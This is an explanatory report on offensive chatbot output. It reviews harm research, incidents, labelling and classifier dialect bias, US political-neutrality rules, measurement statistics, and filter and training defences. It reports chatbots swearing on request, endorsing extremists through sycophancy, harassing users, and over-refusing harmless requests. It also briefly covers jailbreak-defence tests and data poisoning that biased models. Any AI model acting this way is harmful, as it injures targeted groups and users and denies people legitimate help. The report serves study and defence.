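If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.41 means that the average person who read the hateful material was more negative about the targeted group than about 66% of those who hadn't. The shift is substantial, but the interval nearly reaches zero, so the true effect could be tiny. The figure for depression is very large (it would put the average exposed person above 87% of the others), but it rests on two results. It justifies more research but is too uncertain for a company to base its plans on.

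Exposure did not increase support for hateful content or political violence. The link with violent behaviour comes only from correlational studies, so it may exist because violent people read more hate.

None of this research concerned chatbots. People may react to an insult in a public thread in much the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, so the results probably apply better to chatbots' public replies than to private chats. Abuse from a companion chatbot that someone confides in might hurt more than a stranger's comment, or it might hurt less because no person meant it. An experiment could test this by showing people identical insults labelled as written by a human or a machine.

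Bystanders can react in more than one way. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) had 2,622 Germans and Americans each judge eight invented social media posts. A random selection of participants answered questions about free speech before seeing the posts, and the rest answered them afterwards. Those who had just read the posts were less tolerant of extreme views and less keen on an uncensored internet, but the exposure also dulled their reaction to such content. The participants were acting as moderators, so the results might differ for people whom a post attacks.

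The same study shows why a company should grade offensive replies instead of just counting them. Only 2% of Americans and 5% of Germans rated as very or extremely hateful a statement that women are just different from men, compared with 83% and 87% for a statement that women should be killed. Participants also judged attacks on women and Muslim immigrants more harshly than attacks on supporters of a political party.

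In the experiment reported in *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand*, people read online comments while lying in a brain scanner. One group read comments that demeaned Arab and Muslim migrants. The other group read comments that were also unpleasant in tone but attacked no minority, so tone alone can't explain a difference between the groups. The researchers concluded that the hateful comments impaired the brain's processing of other people's pain. This doesn't show that anyone went on to treat a migrant worse.

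### What offensive output costs the company

In January 2024 the support chatbot of the British parcel firm DPD could not tell a customer where his parcel was. According to the University of Sydney (2026), he asked it to write a poem criticising DPD, then to swear, and it did both. Fortune (2024) quotes it as saying, with an obscenity, that it would be as helpful as possible "even if it means swearing".

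The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that one post about the exchange got 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD blamed an error that followed a system update the day before and disabled the AI part of the chat.

The chatbot demeaned nobody except DPD. The customer had asked it to swear, and his real complaint was the missing parcel. We don't know how much the episode cost DPD, because the company's statement gave no figure. The number of views is a poor measure of the cost, because most of the people who shared the joke don't run online shops. People waiting for a parcel usually haven't chosen the courier, so DPD would lose business mainly if the shops cared about the episode.

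*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and classified the failures it found by their most serious consequence for the company running the chatbot. The main harm was damage to reputation in almost 90% of cases, legal liability in just over 10%, and financial loss in only two cases. The company changed nothing after 69% of the incidents, repaired the chatbot after 19%, and shut it down after 12%.

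These figures probably overstate the importance of reputation. The researchers, who work for a company that sells AI testing, could include only failures that had become public, so they would have missed a private complaint even if it lost a firm its largest customer. They also rated an incident as severe if the international press covered it, whether or not sales fell. The high share of companies that changed nothing suggests that many found the embarrassment bearable.

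The largest sum in this literature is a $100 billion fall in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which Le Jeune and colleagues attribute to a factual error, rather than offensive text, in a promotional video for its chatbot Bard. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) says only that the fall closely coincided with criticism of Alphabet's technical readiness in AI. Investors may have been worried that Google was falling behind its rivals, a concern that a parcel company's chatbot would not raise by swearing.

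Market-wide research doesn't show how much a single chatbot's offensive output cost its owner. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to test whether shares that are more sensitive to news about AI risks earn different returns. They did for at least one category of risk, but not for AI risk in general. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a more relevant study, in which share prices reacted less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk.

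Companies rarely supply the missing figures. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The filings have to cover what a reasonable investor would consider important, so harm to other people appears only if it threatens the company's finances. In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet's filings had already warned investors about that type of risk, but such a warning doesn't show how the reply affected the student.

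Removing a risky feature after selling it can also be expensive, and is harder than never offering it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) found that after Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, the number of user posts that mentioned "refund" rose from 3 to 321, or from 0.10% to 3.30% of posts. These figures count posts, not refunds, but the app depends on subscriptions, and Luka gave the feature back to some users a month later.

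None of these studies asked customers whether they blamed the company or would stop buying from it. Researchers could test this by showing some shoppers the whole DPD exchange and others only the obscene reply, then asking how much they blame DPD and which courier they would pick. If the second group blamed DPD much more, companies would have good reason to publish the full conversation whenever a cropped screenshot spreads.

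### Embarrassment or injury

Some people consider offensive chatbot output mainly an embarrassment, because a user has usually asked for it, and a distraction from more serious risks. Others argue that it harms people, because chatbots talk to millions, some chatbots post in public, some users are vulnerable, and hateful text harms the groups it targets, which did not request it.

The claim that users asked for the offensive output fits DPD perfectly but Replika very badly, since many of Replika's reviewers had told the chatbot to stop. In *RealHarm*, deliberate abuse by users caused only 15% of the incidents, although that figure covers every kind of failure, not just offensive output. A user's request also doesn't settle whether a joke does harm, because the people it demeans didn't ask for it. If the user reads the joke alone and forgets it, the harm to those people is probably negligible.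 If the chatbot posts it publicly under the request, the user's consent doesn't cover most of the people who see it.

The claim about distraction is partly right. Nothing in the research on offensive text is as serious as Siri's answer about opioids and alcohol, and a company with only one tester should have that person look for dangerous advice before swearing. But offensive output and dangerous advice can have the same cause. The chatbot that told a user it loved Himmler was agreeing with whatever the user said, as other chatbots do when they encourage a suicidal person. Only adding swear words to a blocklist will not reduce either problem, but training the chatbot to disagree when it should will reduce both.

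Scale matters mostly when the output is public. If a chatbot writes 100 hateful replies in private chats, about 100 people read them. If each reply appears in a public thread with 500 readers, the number is 50,000. But a larger audience increases the harm only if the text is harmful to begin with, and 800,000 views of a rude poem about a courier company may have injured nobody. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 are a much stronger case of harm, because they attacked Jews and reached a large audience.

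The argument about vulnerable users has the most direct support, because the evidence comes from chatbots' own users, including minors. The lawsuits over self-harm suggest that the stakes are also highest for these users. The argument about targeted groups has better causal evidence, but all of it comes from text that people wrote, and it shows worse attitudes, not more support for violence. The evidence favours calling it an injury when a chatbot harasses someone who has refused, or publishes hatred of a group. There is little reason to call requested swearing in a private chat worse than embarrassing.

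Suppose the kitchen shop's bot makes three mistakes on a Friday. It writes a filthy poem about the shop at a customer's request, calls another customer stupid for misspelling "gasket", and tells a third that a kettle with a scorched plug is safe to use. The poem is the one that will spread online. A toxicity classifier would probably flag the poem and the insult but pass the advice about the plug. The shop should ring the kettle's owner at once, apologise to the insulted customer that afternoon, and leave the poem until Monday.

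## Defining and measuring offensive output

To find out whether its bot has become ruder since last month, the kitchen shop has to count the rude replies in both months. Two employees who read the same replies should get about the same number, but they won't if one counts every swear word and the other counts only insults. The shop needs a written rule for what counts as rude, and then a way to apply it to more replies than anyone can read.

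### A rule that labellers can apply

According to *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), researchers normally call a reply toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Labellers, who sort text into categories, usually for pay, must therefore predict how an unknown person will react. A man who believes that Jews control the banks may well leave when a chatbot contradicts him, even though the company should want the chatbot to contradict him.

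A rule is easier to apply if it describes what the reply does. A company could turn the definition of offensive output into instructions to read the reply with the conversation before it, and to mark the reply as offensive if it does any of the following.

1. It insults or threatens a real person or a group of people.
2. It makes a sexual remark to or about someone who has not invited it, or who has asked the chatbot to stop.
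3. It treats people as inferior because of their race, religion, sex, disability or a similar trait.
4. It agrees with, praises or encourages someone who does any of these things.

Labellers also need to know what doesn't count as offensive. Quoting or explaining an insult is acceptable if the reply doesn't endorse it, and so is swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. Insults that users request about themselves are acceptable until they ask the chatbot to stop.

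Suppose a student asks about a word in an American novel from the 1880s. The chatbot repeats the word, says it is a slur for Black people and explains why the characters use it. Under this rule the reply is not offensive, because it only reports the slur. If the chatbot then used the word in its own summary of the plot, that reply would be offensive.

Suppose a user who has missed a deadline asks for a telling-off, and the chatbot calls him an idle lump. The reply doesn't count as offensive, because he asked for the insult and is its only target. If he asks for the same insult about his sister, the reply counts as offensive, though a labeller would give it the lowest grade of severity. Companies that find this too strict can write a wider exception for requested insults, as long as every labeller applies the same one.

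Dark jokes are harder to label. Suppose a user asks for a joke about dying, and the chatbot tells one in which a doctor gives a patient "ten" to live. The patient asks whether that means months, and the doctor says "nine". The joke passes because it demeans nobody. If the user had just said that his mother was in a hospice, the same joke would be cruel, but it still wouldn't insult or demean anyone. Labellers should record it separately as tactless, because a rule against hurtful timing would again require them to guess how people would react. A joke fails if its point is that disabled people would be better off dead, regardless of who asked for it.

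### How far labellers agree

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, showed each of 1,351 tweets to five paid workers and asked whether the tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. On the second question, pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time. That sounds respectable, but people who answer at random also agree fairly often. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

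$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.48 for whether a tweet could offend anyone, and this implies that chance alone would have produced 54% agreement. It was only 0.30 for whether the tweet offended the workers themselves.

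Other studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale, and get similar results. *AustroTox* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.49 for posts in Austrian German. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites an earlier study in which researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech reached only 0.38. *Just Say No* (2021), which used conversation threads that included chatbots' replies, reports 0.45 for text by people and 0.32 for text by chatbots. The figure for chatbots is probably lower because more of their text made no sense.

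AustroTox gives 0.667 as the lowest alpha that supports even tentative conclusions when labellers are supposed to apply a fixed rule. None of these studies reached it, but combining several people's labels helps. *Just Say No* counted a text as offensive if at least two of five workers said it was, and on 40 threads the combined labels matched a careful in-house labeller's with an F1 score of 91 out of 100.

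Combining labels doesn't help when disagreements reflect real differences between groups, because the majority vote then depends mostly on whom the company hired to label. *Modeling subjectivity* also cites a study in which African American and LGBTQ labellers judged comments more toxic than a control group did. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research from 2022 in which labellers with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

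The company should therefore keep each person's label as well as the majority label. Before labelling in bulk, it can have ten people label the same 200 replies and discuss the ones they disagreed on, then rewrite the rule and repeat the exercise with new replies. If alpha stays low, the company should disregard small changes in its monthly figures.

### Classifiers and African American English

A toxicity classifier learns from labels, including the mistaken ones. Sap and colleagues studied how this affects African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans but not limited to them. They trained a classifier on each of two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000.

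The first classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in what the researchers call white-aligned English. The second wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. "Wrongly" here means the classifier disagreed with the original labellers, so if those labellers mistook harmless AAE for abuse, the true error rates were higher.

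The problem did not show up in overall accuracy. The first classifier correctly classified 94.3% of AAE tweets but only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Labellers must have marked most of the AAE tweets in that dataset as offensive, so a classifier could score well by flagging nearly all of them. A company has to measure wrong flags separately for each group.

Sap and colleagues inferred each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that recognising a dialect from writing is contested and that such a model may have learned stereotypes. But the gap also appeared when writers had reported their own race, with classifiers 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive if its writer was African American.

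Some of the bias seems to come from labellers who don't recognise the dialect. Without a hint, workers said that 42.5% of AAE tweets could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers told workers the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the writer's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Using labellers who speak the dialect would probably work better than giving hints.

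Later research mostly confirms the result. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested six ready-made tools on tweets, YouTube videos and interviews. Most of the tools scored AAE expressions as more toxic or negative, though the effect was weaker for the interviews. One of the paper's examples contains no slur or swear word. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more toxic.

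| Classifier | "I can't forget you" | "Cant fuhgit you" |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Detoxify | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Detoxify Unbiased | 0.02 | 0.53 |

Developers can reduce the bias. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to recognise abuse while discouraging it from relying on signs of African American English (AAE). It wrongly flagged substantially less AAE text, and its accuracy hardly changed.

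Newer tools can also fail to flag toxic text. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators on requests in five varieties of English, including Jamaican and Singaporean English. One filter blocked too many harmless requests in dialect, whereas OpenAI's moderation service missed toxic ones. Classifiers can also miss prejudice expressed without rude words. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), poisoned models associated AAE speakers with laziness and crime in replies that Detoxify scored as barely toxic.

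The bias can also reach the chatbot's training. A company that cleans its logs with a biased filter discards the conversations of people who did nothing wrong. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related fault in reward models, which were 4% less accurate on average at predicting people's preferences when the text was in African American English than when it was in mainstream white English. The models often scored the mainstream version of the same text higher, even when the user had written in African American English. A company can check its filters and reward models for these faults with pairs of sentences that mean the same thing, like those in the table.

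### The dispute over political neutrality

In the United States, the limits companies place on what their chatbots write have become a political question. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that answers must not be skewed to favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

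The order gives examples of what it opposes. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as the Pope, in its pictures. Another refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. The order doesn't mention insults or hate speech, so it doesn't obviously forbid a rule like the one above. But the text leaves room for an official to decide that "treats people as inferior because of their race" is itself an ideological standard.

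Much of the criticism concerns this vagueness. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, as calling neutrality "an impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends. R Street, a free-market think tank, considers neutrality a worthy aim but doubts that officials could easily enforce it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), another digital rights group, argues instead that valuable federal contracts would lead companies to change the models they offer everyone and to abandon work that makes those models less biased.

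Lawfare's *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order* defends the order's operative parts but not its rhetoric. It treats the order's principles as specifications for a product the government is buying, and notes that a vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. It concedes that no model can be free of any viewpoint, but argues that a model can achieve "weak" neutrality by not taking firm positions on contested questions unless asked.

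The requirements have since become more modest for many contracts. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to ask vendors for documents and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for bias test results. This guidance lapses after two years unless the office extends it. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued its final contract clause on 28 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause replaces the earlier framework of principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity.

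The vagueness remains. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports that the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that EFF's legal director said could mean very different things to different people. The Defense Department is keeping both principles. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* says its contractors will have 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect reply.

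The critics are right that "ideological" needs a definition that two officials would apply in the same way, just as "offensive" needs one that two labellers would apply in the same way. Weak neutrality is easier to test, because a tester can swap the sides and see whether the chatbot's behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes such a test, with 1,350 pairs of requests on the same subject from opposite political positions. A model is even-handed if it helps both sides with similar depth and evidence.

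Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. All have since had successors. Anthropic used one of its own models as the grader. Other models agreed with that grader on 92–94% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. Graders who agree can still share a mistake, so higher agreement doesn't prove that the models graded better than people. The test covered only single replies, mostly on US politics.

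Grok came near the top of this test but last in the Anti-Defamation League's antisemitism test the same year. The two tests may have used different versions or settings of Grok. Still, a chatbot can treat Democrats and Republicans alike and also let hatred of Jews pass, so a company that has checked its chatbot for political balance still has to check it for offensive output.

### Classifiers, prompt sets and red teams

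A company can run a toxicity classifier on every reply its chatbot sends. This gives a continuous estimate of how much offensive output users see, but the estimate includes all the classifier's mistakes. Testers can also send a fixed list of messages, called a prompt set, to each version of a chatbot. Using the same messages makes it easier to compare versions, but the results can't show how often real users see offensive output, because testers chose the messages.

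Red teaming means trying to make the system fail before others do. Red teamers change their approach until something works, so they find faults that a fixed list of tests would miss. The number they find depends on their skill and how long they keep trying. If five testers find twelve faults one week and six the next, the chatbot may have improved, or the testers may have run out of ideas.

The best-known early prompt set is *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues published in 2020. They took about 100,000 sentence openings from web text, had models continue them, and scored the results with Perspective. Even harmless openings sometimes led to toxic text. The set suited models that only continued the text they were given, and it is a poor measure of how a current chatbot behaves in conversation. Perspective's errors also affect the scores, and people don't agree much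 about this kind of text. In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023), three workers labelled each continuation, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.36.

Companies now often have a language model grade answers using a detailed rule. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political angles. The grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side only, and refusing without good reason. Amplifying the user's view is close to what Grok did when it matched the tone of extremist posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is unbiased, the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

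OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of replies showed any political bias. Emotionally charged questions in the prompt set drew moderate bias, but few people ask such questions, so both results can be right. OpenAI's post doesn't give the sample's size or the grader's error rate. The estimate also doesn't measure offensive output, since a chatbot can express a political opinion politely.

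Results also go out of date. Before the 2024 US election, researchers at MIT put 12,000 questions to a dozen leading models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers. Kulp (2025) reports that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over those months. A company should therefore rerun its prompt set regularly, even if it hasn't changed anything itself, because its supplier may have changed the model.

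### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier that catches 95% of offensive replies and wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable ones seems reliable. In a test on 1,000 offensive and 1,000 acceptable replies, it would flag 950 offensive replies and 10 acceptable ones, so about 99% of its flags would be right.

Real traffic is very different. If 1 reply in 10,000 is offensive, a million replies contain 100 offensive ones and 999,900 acceptable ones. The classifier flags 95 of the offensive replies and 9,999 of the acceptable ones. The share of flags that are right is

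$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

Most of the classifier's flags are wrong because acceptable replies are so common, not because the classifier has got worse. Wrongly flagging even 1% of acceptable replies produces far more wrong flags than there are offensive replies. For half of the flags to be right, the company would have to cut that rate to less than 0.01%.

The classifier is still useful for choosing which replies people should read. At ten seconds each, reading all 10,094 flagged replies takes about 28 hours and finds 95 of the 100 offensive ones. Finding the same number by reading at random would take over 2,600 hours.

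Using the flags to estimate the true rate is riskier. If $F$ is the share of replies that the classifier flags, $s$ the share of offensive replies it catches and $f$ the share of acceptable replies it wrongly flags, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{F - f}{s - f}$$

With the figures above, the formula correctly gives 1 in 10,000. But if the company believes that $f$ is 1% when it is really 1.1%, the formula gives about 12 in 10,000. A classifier's wrong-flag rate can easily shift that much when more users write in a dialect it misclassifies. The company would then mistake a change in how its users write for a sharp rise in offensive output.

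### What a sample with no offensive replies proves

Instead of relying on a classifier, a company could have people read 3,000 replies chosen at random. If none is offensive, the true rate may still be well above zero. When the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding nothing in $n$ replies is $(1-p)^n$. The usual practice is to set this chance at 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = \frac{1}{1000}$$

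If reviewers read 3,000 replies and find none offensive, the true rate may still be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot that writes ten million replies a day would send 10,000 offensive ones. When a sample contains no offensive replies, the highest plausible rate is about 3 divided by the number of replies read. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 therefore requires reading 30,000 replies without finding an offensive one, which takes about 83 hours at ten seconds each.

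This calculation assumes readers recognise every offensive reply. If they catch only 80%, the limit for the sample of 3,000 rises to 1 in 800. Given how much labellers disagree, the company should mix known offensive replies into the sample to see how many its readers miss.

### Long conversations, other languages and hostile users

The calculation also assumes that replies are independent, but replies in the same conversation are not. A chatbot that has turned abusive will often stay abusive, because its earlier replies are in the context. If the 3,000 replies come from 100 long conversations, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent replies, which would put the limit near 3%. The company should sample whole conversations, including many long ones. Labellers who see only single replies will also miss some offences, such as a sexual remark made after the user has said "stop".

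Other languages need their own samples because a general sample contains too few replies in each. If 2% of a chatbot's replies are in Portuguese, 3,000 random replies include about 60 in Portuguese. Even if none of those 60 is offensive, the true rate could be almost 5%. If the chatbot sends ten million replies a day, that could mean nearly 10,000 offensive Portuguese replies a day. The readers must also know the language well enough to recognise its insults, and a translated prompt set may leave out insults that exist only in that language.

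Hostile users are rare in most samples and draw worse replies. BlenderBot 3's rates of inappropriate replies were 0.59% in ordinary conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. At those rates, a chatbot with 5% adversarial traffic has an overall rate of 0.68%. If bad publicity raises that share to 25%, the overall rate rises by about half, to 1.04%, though the chatbot hasn't changed. Measuring a separate rate for each group lets the company tell whether the chatbot has become worse or more of its users are hostile. The company needs new hostile conversations for each measurement, because attackers will stop using whatever the last version learned to resist.

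## Reducing offensive output without blocking too much

A company can try to reduce its chatbot's offensive output at six points: the training data, the replies that training rewards, the system prompt, a filter on users' messages, a filter on the chatbot's replies, and the substitute reply users see when a filter blocks something. Changes at any of these points can also cause over-blocking, which means refusing or removing acceptable text because it resembles offensive text.

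### Choosing the training data

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared many of these methods on the original BlenderBot and smaller models. It tested two ways of cleaning the Reddit conversations used to train the smaller models. Removing each example that a toxicity classifier flagged kept 70% of the data and cut the share of toxic replies from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing everything by users who often wrote toxic posts kept only 30% of the data but cut the share only to 11.1%, because much of the abuse came from people who were usually polite.

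Cleaning the data adds no delay when the chatbot replies, but it leaves the model few examples of how to answer an abusive user and may make it worse at recognising abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers added text from the message board 4chan to clean training data. Models trained on more of this text were more toxic at first, but ended up less toxic once the researchers steered them away from toxicity, perhaps because a model that can recognise abuse is easier to steer away from it. This finding applies to the early training of models that will be corrected later, so it doesn't justify leaving abuse in chat logs.

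Cleaning training data also misses some offensive text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined 257,210 sentences that had passed several training-data filters. A newer safety model classified 2,948 of them, about 1%, under toxicity and unfair representation.

### Training on preferred replies

The company can replace the reply in a bad example and train on the result instead of deleting the example, as Optimus does with poisoned chat logs. Xu and colleagues tested an early version of this method, substituting a change of subject for the reply wherever their classifier had flagged the message or the reply. People then judged the chatbot's replies in 180 hostile conversations. The share of acceptable replies rose from 55% to 75.6% with this training, and to 87.2% when the same classifier was used as a filter instead.

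This kind of training adds no delay either, and nobody can switch it off by removing a filter. Its main drawback is over-refusal, where the model itself refuses harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill (stop) a Python process. A model trained to refuse questions about killing may refuse this question too. The usual remedy, which Meta also tried with BlenderBot, is to train on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with normal answers.

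The training can also fail against hostile users. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* cites a study which found that such training bypasses the mechanism that produces toxic text without removing it, so these users may find wording that still activates it.

### Writing the system prompt

A company can add instructions to the system prompt in minutes, and they slow the model only slightly, but they are weak protection. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested defences against people who try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A defence that only added text to the prompt cut successful attacks by 12.1% and usefulness by 1.5%. A filter with 7 billion weights cut successful attacks by 79.9% and usefulness by 9.6%.

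Instructions about tone can apparently do more harm than good. Xu and colleagues trained a small model to follow style labels, a precursor of the system prompt. In hostile conversations, 62.2% of its replies were acceptable with no label, 60% with the label "calm" and 21.1% with "hostile". xAI instructed Grok to match the tone of posts, which could have the same effect as the "hostile" label when a post was hostile.

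Even an innocent instruction can cause refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt placed them in a criminal-law setting. Telling the models that the request had legal authority behind it also increased refusals. A company should therefore retest harmless messages as well as hostile ones after any change to the system prompt.

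### Filtering what users send

An input filter scores the user's message before the model answers. If the score is above a threshold, the software sends a substitute reply. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives a typical limit on the filter's delay of 50 milliseconds, which few people would notice. Some recent filters write out their reasoning before they decide, which takes much longer. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, compared filters built on the same model with and without this step and found that the reasoning did not make them more accurate.

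Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested an input filter on a small chatbot. Without the filter, the chatbot answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts. The filter, Jev, is a model that returns a probability instead of a written answer. When it blocked every prompt it rated at least 50% likely to be harmful, the chatbot answered 2.4%, but refusals of 250 harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, whose makers chose them to look dangerous, so the refusal rate would be lower in ordinary conversation.

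An input filter can't stop an offensive reply to an innocent message, because it checks only the user's message. It can also flag a harmless message because it contains a risky word. In the *COGNIT-Guard* tests, one ready-made model wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal questions that contained risky words.

### Filtering what the chatbot writes

An output filter can catch an offensive reply whatever the user typed. Xu and colleagues screened both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and had the chatbot change the subject whenever a filter flagged something. They also paid people to provoke chatbots and label the replies, collected 5,784 such conversations, and trained a better filter on them. The table shows the results on the 180 hostile conversations, and how often each version changed the subject in friendly ones.

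| Protection | Acceptable replies in hostile conversations | Changes of subject in friendly conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | Not applicable |
| Training to change the subject | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Filter for sensitive subjects, such as politics and religion | 73.3% | 8.0% |
| Filter for abuse | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Filters for abuse and sensitive subjects | 92.2% | 8.0% |
| Filter trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
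| The same, plus the filter for sensitive subjects | 96.6% | 4.8% |

The filter trained on provoked conversations caught more abuse than the ordinary one and interrupted fewer friendly users. Better training examples can reduce both missed abuse and needless interruptions, whereas adjusting a filter's threshold alone reduces one but increases the other.

An output filter that waits for the whole reply delays the first word the user sees. A filter can instead check the text as the model writes it and stop the reply when it detects a problem, but the user may already have read part of the offensive text. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes filters of both kinds. In a comparison in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter version that checked text as it appeared was slightly less accurate, with an average F1 score of 80.5, against 82.1 for the one that read finished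 replies.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists typical errors of its filter, including misjudged replies that refuse at first and then comply, and false alarms caused by a single word or by the user's message. The training data therefore paired each safe reply with an unsafe one that answered the same prompt in similar words. The filter could not tell the two apart by vocabulary, so it had to learn what made one of them harmful.

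According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a pair of filters that screened every word of input and output, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a simple classifier checks the model's internal numbers and passes only suspicious exchanges to a separate filter. This took a hundredth of the computing power of using the separate filter alone. *Exstill* reports that the newer system adds about 1% to computing and refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. However, harmful exchanges that the simple classifier misses never reach the stronger filter. Anthropic's newer tests concerned dangerous weapons, which are easier to distinguish from ordinary conversation than insults are, so a filter for offensive text would probably refuse more harmless queries.

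### Choosing the substitute reply

A prewritten reply takes no time to produce, but it affects whether people keep using the chatbot. Xu and colleagues trained one version of BlenderBot to give a bland apology and another to suggest a new subject. People preferred the ordinary chatbot to the one that apologized by 60% to 40%. They also preferred it to the one that changed the subject, by 54% to 46%, but that difference could have been due to chance.

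Xu and colleagues trained their chatbot to change the subject, but the new subjects were chosen at random from a list of 1,087. One training example answered a user who hated everyone by offering to talk about Party City, an American chain of party shops. That reply is harmless if the user is trolling but cruel if he is desperate, so a chatbot needs different replies for abuse, distress and requests it can't fulfil. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that people preferred different responses to different kinds of sexual harassment. They also cite a study in which changing the subject and using the person's name was the most effective way to stop repeated abuse.

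The substitute reply should never accuse the user. Most flags on ordinary traffic are wrong, so an accusation would usually insult an innocent person. A kitchen shop's bot, for example, could say that it can't help with that message and offer to check an order or transfer the user to an employee.

### Why layers do not simply multiply

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of offensive replies. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If the same wording fools both, they miss nearly 10% together, and the second filter is almost useless. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for everything in between. If the filters miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share that both miss is

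$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With both shares at 10%, this equals $0.01 + 0.09\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

Five safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, according to the arithmetic in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). Real filters do worse than independence would predict. In the *CASCADE* tests, a small filter alone cut successful attacks by 54%, and the 7-billion-weight filter alone cut them by 79.9%. If the two had failed independently, 9.2% of the attacks would have got past both, but 13.3% did.

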